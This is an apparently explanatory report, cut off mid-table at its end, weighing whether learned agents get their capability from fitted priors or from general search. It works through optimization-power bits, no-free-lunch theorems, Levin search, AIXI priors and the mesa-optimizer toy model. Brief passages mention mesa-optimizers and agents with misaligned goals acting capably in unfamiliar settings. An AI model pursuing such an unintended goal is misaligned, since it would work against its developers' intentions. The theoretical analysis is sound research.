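# Where the optimization power of a learned agent comes from: fitted priors or general search

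## What is optimization power, and where could a learned agent get it?

An AI agent is a computer program that takes actions in pursuit of a goal. It might repair software, play chess, or plan a delivery route. Developers rarely write such programs by hand today. Instead, they train a neural network, usually by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to the network's parameters, each in the direction that improves its score. The result is a learned agent, which is then used on problems that may or may not resemble those it was trained on.

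A learned agent may succeed because training gave it expectations and habits that suit the problem, or because it worked out the solution on the spot by generating possibilities and testing them. Most successes mix the two, and researchers disagree, sometimes sharply, about the proportions. The disagreement is easier to state with a unit of optimization power.

### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed one. It requires a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worse to better, and a measure on the space of outcomes, which for a finite space can be a simple count. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one the agent achieved, divide by the number of all possible outcomes, and take minus the base-2 logarithm:

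optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all possible outcomes)

An agent whose result is in the best eighth of possible outcomes has exerted 3 bits of optimization power. Each further bit halves the set of outcomes that are at least as good. *How to measure optimisation power* gives the example of a one-in-a-million result, which comes to 19.9 bits, and then raises the question of what exactly "a million random tries" means.

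The number of bits of optimization power depends on the baseline. Yudkowsky accepts this and notes that people judging a solution tend to ignore whatever looks obvious to them, although a chimpanzee might never find it, so they measure from a higher baseline than pure chance. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews formulas that start from a default distribution, such as what would happen if the agent did nothing. Two agents' bits are comparable only when measured on the same problem with the same baseline.

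Bits also don't measure effort. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared two tasks that each output ten million binary digits, one requiring that all the digits be the same and the other that they form a music file that sounds nice. Only two strings, all ones and all zeros, meet the first requirement, so that task scores more bits, yet a few lines of code solve it. Another commenter imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and so gains more optimization power than Einstein. Yudkowsky does not call this intelligence, a word he reserves for "efficient cross-domain optimization". The password case is still a useful extreme here, because all of the idiot's bits come from prior knowledge and none from searching for a solution.

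### A shopping trip

Suppose a household uses a learned agent to plan its grocery shopping. Training on thousands of past errands gave the agent a prior, which is what an agent expects or is inclined to try before it meets a particular problem. Designers can also build a prior in. This agent's prior favors early-evening trips to a shop on the way home. A prior fits a problem to the degree that it gives high probability to what works, so this one fits an office worker well and a night-shift nurse badly.

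The agent also has heuristics, learned shortcuts that propose or rank options without examining them all. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (Wentworth, 2022) describes one that people use for this errand, which is to find a free slot in the calendar before picking a shop, because time is scarce and shops are plentiful. On a given Tuesday the agent considers four free slots, works out for each whether the frozen food would reach the freezer in time, and discards three. Generating and evaluating candidate solutions like this, while working on a particular problem, is runtime search. The agent needs a world model to predict the thawing, meaning an internal representation from which it can predict the results of actions. The calendar, the opening hours and the thawing time together form a checker, anything that can be used to test whether a candidate solution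 works.

After enough such weeks, the agent might skip the search and go straight from calendar to slot. Researchers call this amortized optimization. The agent learns a direct mapping from problems to solutions, so the work of finding solutions is done during training. How the mapping handles an unfamiliar calendar will depend partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some generalizations from its data over others.

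Language models get their priors mostly from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which they learn to predict text and other data. Reinforcement learning usually follows and makes rewarded behavior more likely. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) define fit precisely for these models as coverage, the probability that the pretrained model puts on high-quality responses. They find that coverage is necessary and sufficient for the success of best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the best.

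### Forty bits, divided

Suppose exactly one plan in 2^40 succeeds. Finding it counts as 40 bits of optimization power, however the agent does it. The agent could draw plans from its prior and test each one until one succeeds. If each draw succeeds with probability p, this takes 1/p draws on average. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) models search this way, with a geometrically distributed number of tries.

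| Source of guesses | Chance per try | Average tries | Bits from the prior | Bits from search | Time at one test per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | 2^-40 | 1.1 trillion | 0 | 40 | about 35,000 years |
| Prior that fits well | 2^-10 | 1,024 | 30 | 10 | 17 minutes |
| Prior that fits badly | 2^-60 | 1.15 quintillion | −20 | 60 | about 37 billion years |

In the second row the prior raises the chance per try from 2^-40 to 2^-10, a factor of 2^30, or about a billion. So the prior supplied 30 bits. The remaining 10 came from search, since log₂ of 1,024 tries is 10. In general:

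log₂ (1/blind chance) = log₂ (chance under the prior/blind chance) + log₂ (1/chance under the prior)

Montañez (2016), in *The Famine of Forte*, calls the first term on the right active information. It can be negative, as it is for the agent in the last row, which does about a million times worse than blind guessing because its prior favors the wrong part of the space. An agent can limit the damage from a bad prior by tossing a coin before each try and guessing blindly on heads. The winning plan's chance on each try then cannot fall below 2^-41, so the average wait is at most twice that of blind guessing, but this can still mean some 2 trillion tries.

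This kind of accounting is older than language models. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, estimated the time a search takes as T/P, where T is the time the right method takes to run and P is its prior probability. He called this ratio the "conceptual jump size", as Grace Solomonoff recounts in *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*. He at first had no proof that a search could be this fast. The mathematician Leonid Levin then found a procedure that is, up to a constant factor.

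*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) extends the result to agents built on language models. Its universal solver, which guesses a method and then runs it, is slower than the best specialized method by a factor proportional to the inverse of that method's prior weight. The paper also shows that the logarithm of the greatest speed-up training can give equals the algorithmic mutual information between the training data and the solution, which is roughly the number of bits by which having the data shortens the shortest description of the solution. In the 40-bit example, training can therefore give a prior its billionfold speed-up only if the data share at least 30 bits of information with the winning plan.

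One should not expect a real system to split as cleanly as the 30 and 10 bits here. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, measure what tools, checkers and search each add to an agent by how many fewer bits someone would have to send the system for it to reconstruct a target. This measure can show progress on hard tasks even when the success rate is near zero. But they warn that when components interact, each one's share depends on the baseline and the order in which they are added. In the table the order hardly matters. Adding search first, with 1,024 blind tries, raises the chance of success from 2^-40 to about 2^-30, which is again 10 bits. The order would matter if failed tries returned error messages, because a well-trained agent can learn from them and an untrained one cannot. There would then be no single right way to divide the gain between training and search.

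### The checker is knowledge too

So far we have not counted the checker's contribution. Without a checker, the agent could draw the winning plan on its thousandth try and have no reason to stop. Checkers also differ enormously in how much they reveal about the winning plan.

Consider a lock with 40 two-way switches that opens only when all 40 are right. If it gives no other sign, it matches the blind-guessing row of the table, and opening it takes about a trillion tries. If each switch also clicks when it is in the right position, 40 tests are enough, because a switch that does not click in one position belongs in the other. The space is the same size, and opening the lock is still worth 40 bits. The knowledge that shortened the search came from the lock, not from the agent's prior or a cleverer search method.

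Achille and Soatto limit their theory to problems with a checker, such as code that must pass unit tests or a theorem that a proof checker can verify, a setting they call "admittedly narrow". An agent with unlimited time can solve these problems without learning, by trying candidates until one passes, so learning only makes the search faster. Many other problems, such as judging whether a business strategy is sound, have no reliable test, so the agent has to learn from past data what a good answer looks like. What it learns is more prior knowledge, even if the agent then uses it to run a very long search.

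### Two strengths of the thesis, and the rival view

The thesis that capability comes from fitted priors comes in a weak form and a strong one.

The weak form holds that every capable agent needs a prior that fits its environment. Arithmetic nearly proves this. A search of 10^30 tries, far more than anyone could run against a slow checker, covers only about 100 bits, and random typing would produce a working program of a few hundred lines far less often than once in 2^100 attempts. Something has to narrow the space first. The no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no search method beats another on average over all possible problems, also support this claim.

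The strong form holds that general search adds little to what the prior supplies, so an agent is capable only where its prior fits the problem. The nearest published statement is *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which argues that human intelligence is itself specialized and that an algorithm outperforms others by fitting its target problem. Goldfeder and colleagues don't fully adopt the strong form, since they want systems that learn new tasks quickly and they recommend world models for planning. They also report a reply from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and from Elon Musk, who hold that the human brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that with finite time and memory, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible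 problems. These two positions are more compatible than they sound, because an agent can be general enough to solve a problem and still take far too long, like the agent in the last row of the table, which takes 37 billion years.

On the rival view, most of a learned agent's optimization power comes from a compact, general problem-solving ability. Wentworth calls the planning part of this ability general-purpose search, a process that takes any goal from a wide class and returns a plan that achieves it. He starts with an everyday example of a colleague who, over a couple of years, built a prototype office, found housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas. The colleague mostly did each job only once and did it decently, although nobody has a ready-made prior for that particular combination of jobs.

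Wentworth's search is also much better than sampling whole plans and testing them. One technique is problem relaxation, in which the planner ignores most of the constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses the answer as a guide to the full one. In a maze, ignoring the walls makes the shortest route a straight line, so straight-line distance to the exit becomes a rough guide to which corridor to try. The planner can then apply the same process to each subproblem. These are general methods for getting feedback on partial plans when the problem itself gives none. Wentworth adds that heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal, so an agent can reuse the heuristics it has learned in one environment for many different goals there.

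Part of the dispute is over what "search" means. Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, uses the word only for a process that evaluates candidates and returns the best. In the discussion under the post, Vendrov estimates that human problem-solvers directly evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities and otherwise rely on abstraction and analogy, and so are "not very search-like". Wentworth considers abstraction and analogy central to general search. The same thinking therefore counts as evidence for fitted habits under Vendrov's definition and for general ability under Wentworth's.

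The range of environments in which an agent is competent does not depend on what we call its methods. Problem relaxation works only where it is useful to set constraints aside and then restore them, so in a sense it too is a prior that has to fit. If it fits nearly every environment that anyone cares about, the strong form is wrong in practice. If it achieves little without a large stock of heuristics specific to each field, the strong form is close to right, even for an agent that searches constantly.

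Forecasters care which view is right because, under the strong form of the fitted-prior view, AI would have to acquire a new prior for each field, while a general problem-solver could become capable in many fields at about the same time. Safety researchers care because an agent with a misaligned goal, one its developers did not intend, is much more dangerous in unfamiliar situations if it can still solve problems there.

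## Do the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a general problem solver?

The no-free-lunch theorems are the best-known mathematical argument against general intelligence. They show that all methods of learning or searching perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so a method that beats blind guessing on some problems must do worse than guessing on others. This doesn't hold for the problems that agents actually face, which are a tiny and very unrepresentative sample of the possible ones. If it did, the strong form of the fitted-prior view would follow from mathematics alone. The theorems still show why every agent needs a prior, and some related results quantify how much a prior helps.

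### Eight ways to label three points

There are eight ways to label three points, A, B and C, each yes or no. Suppose a learner sees that A and B are both yes and has to predict C. Only two of the eight labelings are still possible, and C is yes in one and no in the other. The same is true for every other pair of labels for A and B, so any rule the learner uses, whether "expect more of the same" or "expect a change", gets C right in exactly four of the eight labelings.

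*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the count for any number of points and labels. If there are n points and k possible labels, and the labels of m points are already known, k^(n−m) labelings remain. Each possible label for the next point occurs in k^(n−m−1) of them, or one in k. The paper's example is a function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18 that sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these three observations, and only one in 19 of them sends 0 to 0, the answer most people would give. One of the others takes the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19, and it sends 0 to 9.

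Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the counterpart for search. Their searcher picks a point from a finite space, learns its cost, and uses the costs so far to choose the next point. Averaged over all possible cost functions, every algorithm is equally likely to produce any given sequence of costs, so any performance score computed from the costs has the same average for every algorithm. When the aim is to find a maximum, hill climbing therefore does no better on average than hill descending, and neither beats picking points at random. The three labeled points illustrate this. Suppose an agent searches them for a yes in any order, even one it changes in response to what it finds. It will succeed on its first look in four of the eight labelings, on its second in two, and on its third in one, and the remaining labeling has no yes.

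The theorem counts only distinct points, so an algorithm that keeps revisiting old ones can lose to one that doesn't. The 2020 paper *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* points to the matching choice in learning theory, where its analysis scores a learner only on examples outside the training set. Wolpert and Macready also leave out running time, and they exclude methods such as branch and bound that use the costs of partial solutions. Problem relaxation, which Wentworth counts as part of general search, also uses that kind of information.

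The most important condition here is that every problem gets equal weight. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) questions this assumption. Suppose the labelings "all yes" and "all no" are each three times as likely as any of the other six. After two yeses, the odds of a third are three to one, so "expect more of the same" is a good rule. Wolpert and Macready accept this. They say an algorithm's average performance depends on how well it is aligned with the probability distribution over problems, which is close to what this report calls fit.

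### How rare a good fit is

*The Famine of Forte* shows that, on hard problems, no algorithm can do well on nearly every problem by doing terribly on a few, which an equal average alone would allow. A fixed algorithm can have a chance of success per try of at least q on no more than a fraction p/q of problems, where p is the chance that a single blind guess succeeds.

With p at one in a million and q at one half, the bound is two in a million. This is because, if one option in a million wins, the probabilities the algorithm gives its guesses must add up to 100 percent whatever clues it receives, so at most two options can get half each. In bits, an algorithm can gain b bits over blind guessing on at most a 2^-b share of problems. The well-fitting prior in the 40-bit example supplied 30 bits, which the bound allows on no more than about one problem in a billion.

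The bound applies to the chance of success per try, so it doesn't limit eventual success in the same way. An agent that finds the answer on its thousandth try and stops has a chance per try of about one in a thousand, although it solved the problem. For success within N tries, the same counting gives a bound of N × p/q. With a thousand tries the bound is two problems in a thousand, and with a million there is no limit, since the agent can try every possible answer.

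Montañez also assumes that clues are as likely to mislead as to help. A problem in this framework consists of a set of winning options and a string of information, such as training data, and the count pairs every winning set of a given size with every possible string. In the example of the lock with 40 switches, this means that most of the locks counted click in ways that have nothing to do with which positions are right.

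Montañez presents the result as an answer to the objection that real problems don't follow a uniform distribution, since favorable problems make up a small share of the set whatever the real distribution is. The share is indeed small, but most real problems could still come from it. Montañez himself says that an algorithm can gain on average only if the distribution gives more weight to the problems that suit it.

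A further theorem covers clues that do depend on the answer. It caps the chance of success per try at

(bits that the clues carry about the answer + bits by which answers are predictable in advance + 1) ÷ (bits of difficulty)

A one-in-a-million problem has about 20 bits of difficulty. To succeed half the time on a single try, an agent therefore needs at least 9 bits in total from clues and known regularities, which nine informative yes-or-no answers can supply. An agent with no relevant information is very unlikely to succeed, but a modest amount of information can greatly improve its chances.

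### Chollet's argument and two replies

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, drew a much stronger conclusion from the theorems in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. The essay was mainly about whether AI could rapidly improve itself, but he also claimed that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence". He reasoned that no problem-solving algorithm can beat chance across all possible problems, so intelligence makes sense only relative to a specific problem. In his view, human intelligence is specialized in being human, just as an octopus's is specialized in being an octopus.

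In *Quickies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson found some valuable critiques in the essay but thought this use of the theorem "not a promising sign". He describes the theorem as the trivial statement that nothing outperforms brute-force search on random instances of an optimization problem. The proof does seem trivial, since it is just counting, but that doesn't yet explain why the theorem fails to bear on AI.

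Yudkowsky accepts the no-free-lunch theorem but denies that we live in the average universe it describes, in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. In our universe, a coin that has landed heads a million times is more likely to land heads again than tails. Humans can work on the Moon, where none of their ancestors lived, because learning from experience still works there. They would fail in a universe where the next electron's charge was unrelated to the last one's. Yudkowsky therefore calls a method more general if it does well in a wider range of the environments that a universe like ours tends to produce.

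Chollet infers that because a solver can't work well on all possible problems, it can work well only on a specific problem. This leaves out the many classes of problems between those extremes. A class can be a vanishingly small fraction of all possible problems and still contain every problem anyone will ever want to solve.

### Four predictors of a coin

The MIRI reply makes "more general" concrete with four ways of predicting coin flips. The narrowest is a rule that always gives heads a 73 percent chance. It is ideal for a coin with exactly that rate, and it never learns anything. Laplace's rule of succession starts out without a preference and learns the rate from the flips. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a chance of

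(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

This is one half before the first flip and five sixths after four heads in a row.

The table shows each rule's loss over 1,000 flips. The loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the rule assigned to the whole sequence, so a lower loss is better.

| Sequence of 1,000 flips | Always 50 percent | Always 73 percent heads | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 730 heads, no pattern | 1,000 bits | 841 bits | 846 bits |
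| 70 heads, no pattern | 1,000 bits | 1,789 bits | 372 bits |
| 500 heads, no pattern | 1,000 bits | 1,172 bits | 1,005 bits |
| Heads, tails, tails, repeating | 1,000 bits | 1,410 bits | 924 bits |

The specialized rule beats Laplace's by 5 bits on the coin whose rate of heads it was built for, but loses by more than 1,400 bits on the coin that rarely lands heads. Building in the right rate helps very little here, because a rule that can learn will pick it up from a few hundred flips.

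In the last row Laplace's rule does poorly because it ignores the order of the flips, so its estimate can only settle on one third. A human would notice the repetition and from then on incur almost no loss per flip. But many simple computations produce sequences that look random to humans. The fourth predictor, Solomonoff induction, does well on any sequence that can be generated by a program much shorter than the data.

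The theorem applies to all of these predictors. Averaged over all 2^1000 possible sequences, each does slightly or much worse than the rule that always answers 50 percent. Laplace's rule does worse by only a few bits, which is a small loss in exchange for being able to learn in a universe where coins have stable rates.

### A prior over all programs

Solomonoff induction starts from a prior that covers every pattern a computer can produce. The prior is defined for a fixed computer and a program format in which no program is the beginning of another. Each program has a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. A 20-bit program therefore gets 1,024 times the weight of a 30-bit one. To predict the next symbol in a sequence, the method drops all programs whose output contradicts the data so far and averages the predictions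 of the rest by weight.

Even such a broad mixture loses only a bounded amount to a specialist. Ebtekar and colleagues give the standard bound. A mixture that assigns weight w to a predictor never falls more than log₂(1/w) bits behind it in total. If a 1,000-bit program captures the pattern in a stream of data, Solomonoff induction will be at most 1,000 bits worse than that program however long the stream runs, a negligible loss over a billion bits.

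The main obstacle is that no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, because no general procedure can tell which programs will go on producing output and which will run forever without producing any more. A cleverer design can't get around this. For any predictor that runs on a computer, a simple program can compute the predictor's next prediction and output the opposite. Every such predictor therefore fails completely on some sequence that is only slightly more complex than the predictor itself.

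### A problem solver that fits on one page

Levin search applies the same weights to problem-solving, and it does run on a real computer, provided the problem comes with a checker. In round i, it runs each program of length L ≤ i bits for up to 2^(i−L) steps and passes any output to the checker. Each program gets time in proportion to its weight, so short programs get more than long ones. Each round takes about twice as long as the one before.

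Suppose a program of L bits would solve the problem in T steps. It gets enough time once 2^(i−L) reaches T, and by then the search has used, up to a small constant factor, T × 2^L steps. Since the program's prior probability P is 2^-L, this is the ratio T/P that Solomonoff called the conceptual jump size. (Checking takes time as well, which this leaves out.)

If the right program needs one second to run and is 20 bits long, the search takes about 12 days. At 100 bits, only a dozen characters of text, it takes about three trillion times the age of the universe.

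Levin search will eventually solve any checkable problem that any program can solve, so it is a general problem solver in a sense close to the one in which Hassabis calls the brain general. This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorems. When problems are drawn uniformly from all possible ones, hardly any solutions can be described more briefly than by writing them out in full, so Levin search does no better than blind guessing. It does enormously better than guessing on problems whose solutions have short descriptions, but it is still far too slow to solve interesting ones.

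A better prior makes it faster. If training gives the agent a library of useful parts, the agent can describe the right program in fewer bits, and each bit saved halves the search time. This is probably the clearest case for the weak form of the fitted-prior view. The search method is as general as a method can be, but its usefulness depends on how briefly the agent can describe the answer using what it already knows.

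### An ideal agent with a bad prior

Program length depends on the programming language. A pattern that takes 20 bits to describe in one language could take 500 in another. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that changing the reference machine, the computer that defines program length, changes the number of prediction errors only by a constant. They show that no similar guarantee holds for agents that act.

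Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an idealized agent that puts a Solomonoff-style prior on all computable environments and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's universal intelligence by its average reward over all computable environments, weighted by the same prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score by construction, as long as the measure and AIXI's prior use the same reference machine.

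Leike and Hutter then build what they call a dogmatic prior. It works for any rule of behavior that a computer can follow, such as "do nothing". Half of the prior's weight goes to an environment that looks normal while the agent obeys the rule but gives zero reward forever after the first disobedience. The ordinary mixture of environments gets much less weight, say one thousandth as much. Both make identical predictions as long as the agent obeys, so no evidence can shift its belief from one to the other. The agent therefore puts the odds at a thousand to one that disobeying would end its reward forever. AIXI will keep to the rule as long as it expects the rule to yield more than about a thousandth of the maximum reward.

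Suppose AIXI earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and the rule gets only every third bit right. AIXI still follows the rule, although tossing a coin would get half the bits right on average. A predictor can't get stuck like this because it sees the next bit whatever it guesses, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

The choice of reference machine also affects how agents rank by universal intelligence. Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the reference machine is chosen to suit it. AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when it is measured on a different reference machine from the one that defines its prior.

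Allowing only sensible reference machines, for example those that can imitate one another with short translation programs, may not help. In the thousand-to-one case, the dogmatic machine needs only about 10 extra bits to run the ordinary one, and the translation in the other direction is also short if the rule is simple. Leike and Hutter regard dogmatic machines as unnatural, but they report that an earlier attempt to define a natural machine failed. One could also force the agent to explore more. Some agents of this kind approach the best achievable reward in the long run whichever reference machine is used, but they must first try actions that they have good reason to think are extremely dangerous.

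So even an agent with unlimited computing power and faultless reasoning still depends on its prior. This is about as strong as support for the weak form could be. But we can't infer much from it about the priors that training produces, because Leike and Hutter designed theirs to harm the agent's performance.

### General over what?

If the ranking of agents depends on how environments are weighted, anyone who claims that a system is general should state the weights. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence only relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a performance measure and a budget of resources. On this account, the claim that a system is AGI is undefined unless all four are specified. Among other requirements, the system must succeed on most tasks drawn from the distribution, learn new ones quickly and benefit from experience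 with earlier ones.

The proof that generality is relative to the task distribution is short. If an agent does well on one task and badly on another, it will score well on a distribution containing only the first and badly on a distribution containing only the second. This is correct, but the same argument applies to a car's fuel economy, which depends on the route, and people still find fuel economy figures useful.

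Majumdar also argues that arbitrarily small changes in the task distribution can destroy an agent's generality, but an agent that fails far fewer tasks than the definition allows is robust to small changes. The proof adds weight to a task that the agent fails, and the agent stops counting as general only when its failures exceed the allowed share. If an agent may fail 5 percent of tasks and currently fails 1 percent, the added weight must be about 4 percent of the new distribution to have this effect.

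It still seems right to me to ask for the distribution of problems, because nobody can test a claim of generality without one. Yudkowsky's reply partly answers this request by pointing to the low-entropy universe we live in. One can measure how much structure that universe's problems share.

### Do real data and neural networks favor simplicity?

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tried to measure it using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some given data. Nobody can compute this length exactly, but any successful compression of the data gives an upper bound on it.

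Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels in datasets. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 yes-or-no labels, which take 100,000 bits to write down. If a network gives each correct label a probability of 90 percent, the labels take only about 0.15 bits each, or 15,000 bits in total. Describing the network itself takes, say, another 10,000 bits after compression, which makes 25,000. Random labels would compress this far with a probability of less than 2^-74,000. Goldblum and colleagues got substantial compression on most of the tabular datasets they tried and on two standard image datasets. They conclude that real labels look nothing like the random ones in the no-free-lunch theorems.

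They then looked at whether networks prefer simple data. In one test, they took tables about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each column into a pixel, and trained image-recognition networks on the result. These pictures have no spatial structure, so the part of the design specialized for images should be useless. The networks still learned, and they could be compressed enough to guarantee most of their accuracy on new examples.

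The guarantee comes from a formula that limits how far the error on new examples can exceed the error in training. With 95 percent confidence, the excess is at most

√((bits to describe the network × 0.69 + 3) ÷ (2 × number of training examples))

For a network that compresses to 10,000 bits and trains on a million examples, this comes to about 6 percentage points. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, so a huge network can still generalize well if what it has learned is simple. But the formula applies only when the new examples come from the same distribution as the training data, so it gives no guarantee for unfamiliar settings.

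Goldblum and colleagues also tested language models on number sequences whose complexity they could measure directly. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave simple sequences exponentially higher probability than complex ones, and its larger versions showed this preference more strongly. Untrained language models with random parameters also showed it. This last result is the most relevant here, because it shows that the preference is an inductive bias of the design and can't have come from data.

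To explain how a random network might favor simplicity, Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) that disproportionately many of a wide network's parameter settings compute something a much narrower network could also compute. Picking settings at random until the network fits the data will therefore tend to give a result that is simpler than it had to be. It isn't yet known whether this extends to everything a short program can do.

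These experiments count against a common reading of the no-free-lunch theorems, that each kind of problem needs its own specially designed learning method. Montañez predicted that researchers would either keep inventing new methods or move to flexible ones that adapt through their parameters. Goldblum and colleagues describe how a single design, the transformer, has taken over tasks that used to have separate methods.

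The findings of Goldblum and colleagues count much less against the strong form of the fitted-prior view, whose defenders can accept all of them. A vision network had to train on airline data before it could predict delays, and afterward it still could not predict clicks. The general learning method produced networks that were each competent only where training had given them a fitting prior.

### Simple in which language?

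Ebtekar and colleagues agree that simplicity is the key but find the explanation incomplete. They ask, "low complexity relative to what, and why?" The past success of a certain notion of simplicity doesn't answer this question, because the counting argument applies to that success as well. If each past problem is treated as a point and its complete solution as the label, then every possible solution to the next problem remains equally common among the possibilities, however many problems have been solved.

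They illustrate this with a toy version of evolution in which each creature in an infinite population is born with some function on the numbers from 0 to 18. On the first three days, only those that answer 4, 8 and 11 correctly survive. If the original population contained all functions in equal proportion, the survivors do no better than chance on the fourth day, and no amount of selection changes that. Evolution could start learning only because chemistry produces some mechanisms, mostly simple ones, more often than others.

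Ebtekar and colleagues propose comparing a predictor only with rivals that someone could actually obtain. A program with next year's sports results written into it would be an excellent predictor, but nobody can obtain it. What someone can obtain depends on the information they already have, called their vantage point. For someone with a good library, the words "Text of Hamlet" specify the entire play. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore measure a program's length for a computer that can look up everything available from the vantage point, and apply Solomonoff's weights to that length.

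The resulting predictor is provably nearly unbeatable. Up to a constant, another predictor, however specialized, can do better only by the number of bits of information about the data that its code contains and that were not available from the vantage point.

The theorem allows unlimited computing time, so it doesn't show that general search is practical. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that with infinite computation perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer. People needed more than two thousand years of accumulated mathematics and engineering, and most of that knowledge served to make the search short enough to finish. The theorem is also about prediction, so it doesn't solve the problem that Leike and Hutter found with agents that act.

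Some researchers have tried to train a Solomonoff-like prior directly into a network. According to Ebtekar and colleagues, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained a network only on the output of random programs so that it would learn to approximate Solomonoff induction (*Learning Universal Predictors*, 2024). Cowsik and colleagues extended this by letting the generator of random programs evolve along with the network (*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, 2026). Ebtekar and colleagues add that such data can't fully explain the networks' success on unseen inputs, because a network can fit the training data and still behave in any way on other inputs, so it must have had a suitable bias to begin with.

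Training a network on random programs is one way to test the two views against each other. If it lets the network learn language or images from much less data, then much of a useful prior isn't specific to any field. Success on more random programs would be weaker evidence of this, because random programs are themselves a particular field.

### How much would have to carry over?

The strong form is a claim about real-world fields that people care about, such as engineering, medicine and law. It can be right only if those fields have little useful structure in common. None of these theorems implies this, because they give all possible problems equal weight or allow the worst possible prior.

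Suppose the earlier agent, whose prior supplied 30 of the 40 bits it needed, moves to a new field where problems are just as hard. If 25 of those 30 bits came from regularities that also hold in the new field, such as arithmetic, cause and effect, and the usefulness of breaking a task into parts, the agent needs about 33,000 tries, or 9 hours at one test per second. If only 5 bits carry over, it needs about 34 billion tries, or about 1,100 years.

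In both cases the agent has a prior and uses search, and the weak form is true. The mathematics is compatible with either number. Which number is closer for a trained network depends on what training puts into it.

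## When does training produce a searcher, and when a store of heuristics?

The best-known answer is that the outcome depends on how varied the training problems are. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) treats this as a question of whether optimization power is better applied in training or at runtime. Tic-tac-toe needs no search, because a few simple rules are enough to play it perfectly. For chess and Go, the best programs of the time ran an explicit search guided by learned heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues suspected that a network trained to play chess well without a built-in search would have to learn something like one. They call a network that does so a mesa-optimizer.

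### A thousand bits to divide

They back this up with a toy model. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, and each needs a completely different policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. Training supplies P bits of optimization power in total, an amount roughly proportional to the number of training steps. Building a searcher that contributes s bits at runtime uses up f(s) of them. Training has to spread the rest over all N situations as heuristics, while the searcher can apply its full s bits to whichever situation comes up. Each situation therefore receives

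(P − f(s))/N + s

bits, and the model assumes that training settles on the s that makes this largest.

Suppose training supplies P = 1,000 bits, and s bits of search require f(s) = 50s of them. Training devoted entirely to search gives 20 bits in every situation, however many kinds of situation there are. Training devoted entirely to heuristics gives 1,000/N bits in each of N kinds of situation, which is 100 bits when N = 10 and 1 bit when N = 1,000. Search is better when N is above 50, because each additional bit of search adds one bit in every situation and removes only 50/N bits of heuristics from each.

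The switch is this abrupt only because each bit of search is assumed to take the same amount of training. The first bits probably take less, since trying two options and keeping the better one is already a search. If f(s) is 2.5s² instead, 20 bits of search still need 1,000 units of training, but at N = 50 the best split uses 250 units for 10 bits of search and 750 for 15 bits of heuristics per situation. The total is 25 bits, against 20 for either method alone. Any further training should then go into heuristics. With P = 2,000, the best split still has 10 bits of search, but 35 bits of heuristics.

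Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the model with evolution. Plants follow policies that evolution tuned directly, and these have to be simple because that tuning is spread over a huge range of circumstances. Animals with nervous systems can work out some of their behavior on the spot. If the model is right, developers who want to avoid learned searchers for safety reasons could train many narrow systems instead of one broad one.

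Nobody knows how to measure f for a real network, so the model can show only the direction of diversity's effect. Even that result assumes that no two situations can share a policy. Suppose 1,000 situations fall into 20 families, and one policy works for each family. Heuristics then give 50 bits per situation and easily beat search. Hubinger and colleagues admit that N is vague because one can divide an environment into situations at many levels. The diversity that matters is what remains after grouping situations that can share a policy.

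### Does search cost more in a more varied world?

The most important assumption here, stated in a footnote, is that the resources needed to build a searcher, f(s), do not depend on N. Hubinger and colleagues justify this by saying that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same in every environment, although they allow that f(s) won't be completely independent of N.

The strong form of the fitted-prior view holds that a search procedure achieves little in a field until training has supplied heuristics for that field, so search requires more resources with each new kind of situation. Suppose a bit of search requires 5N units of resources, where N is the number of kinds of situation, instead of a fixed 50. The two amounts are equal at N = 10, and beyond that 5N is larger.

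| Kinds of situation (N) | Bits from heuristics alone | Bits from search alone, price fixed at 50 | Bits from search alone, price 5N |
|---|---|---|---|
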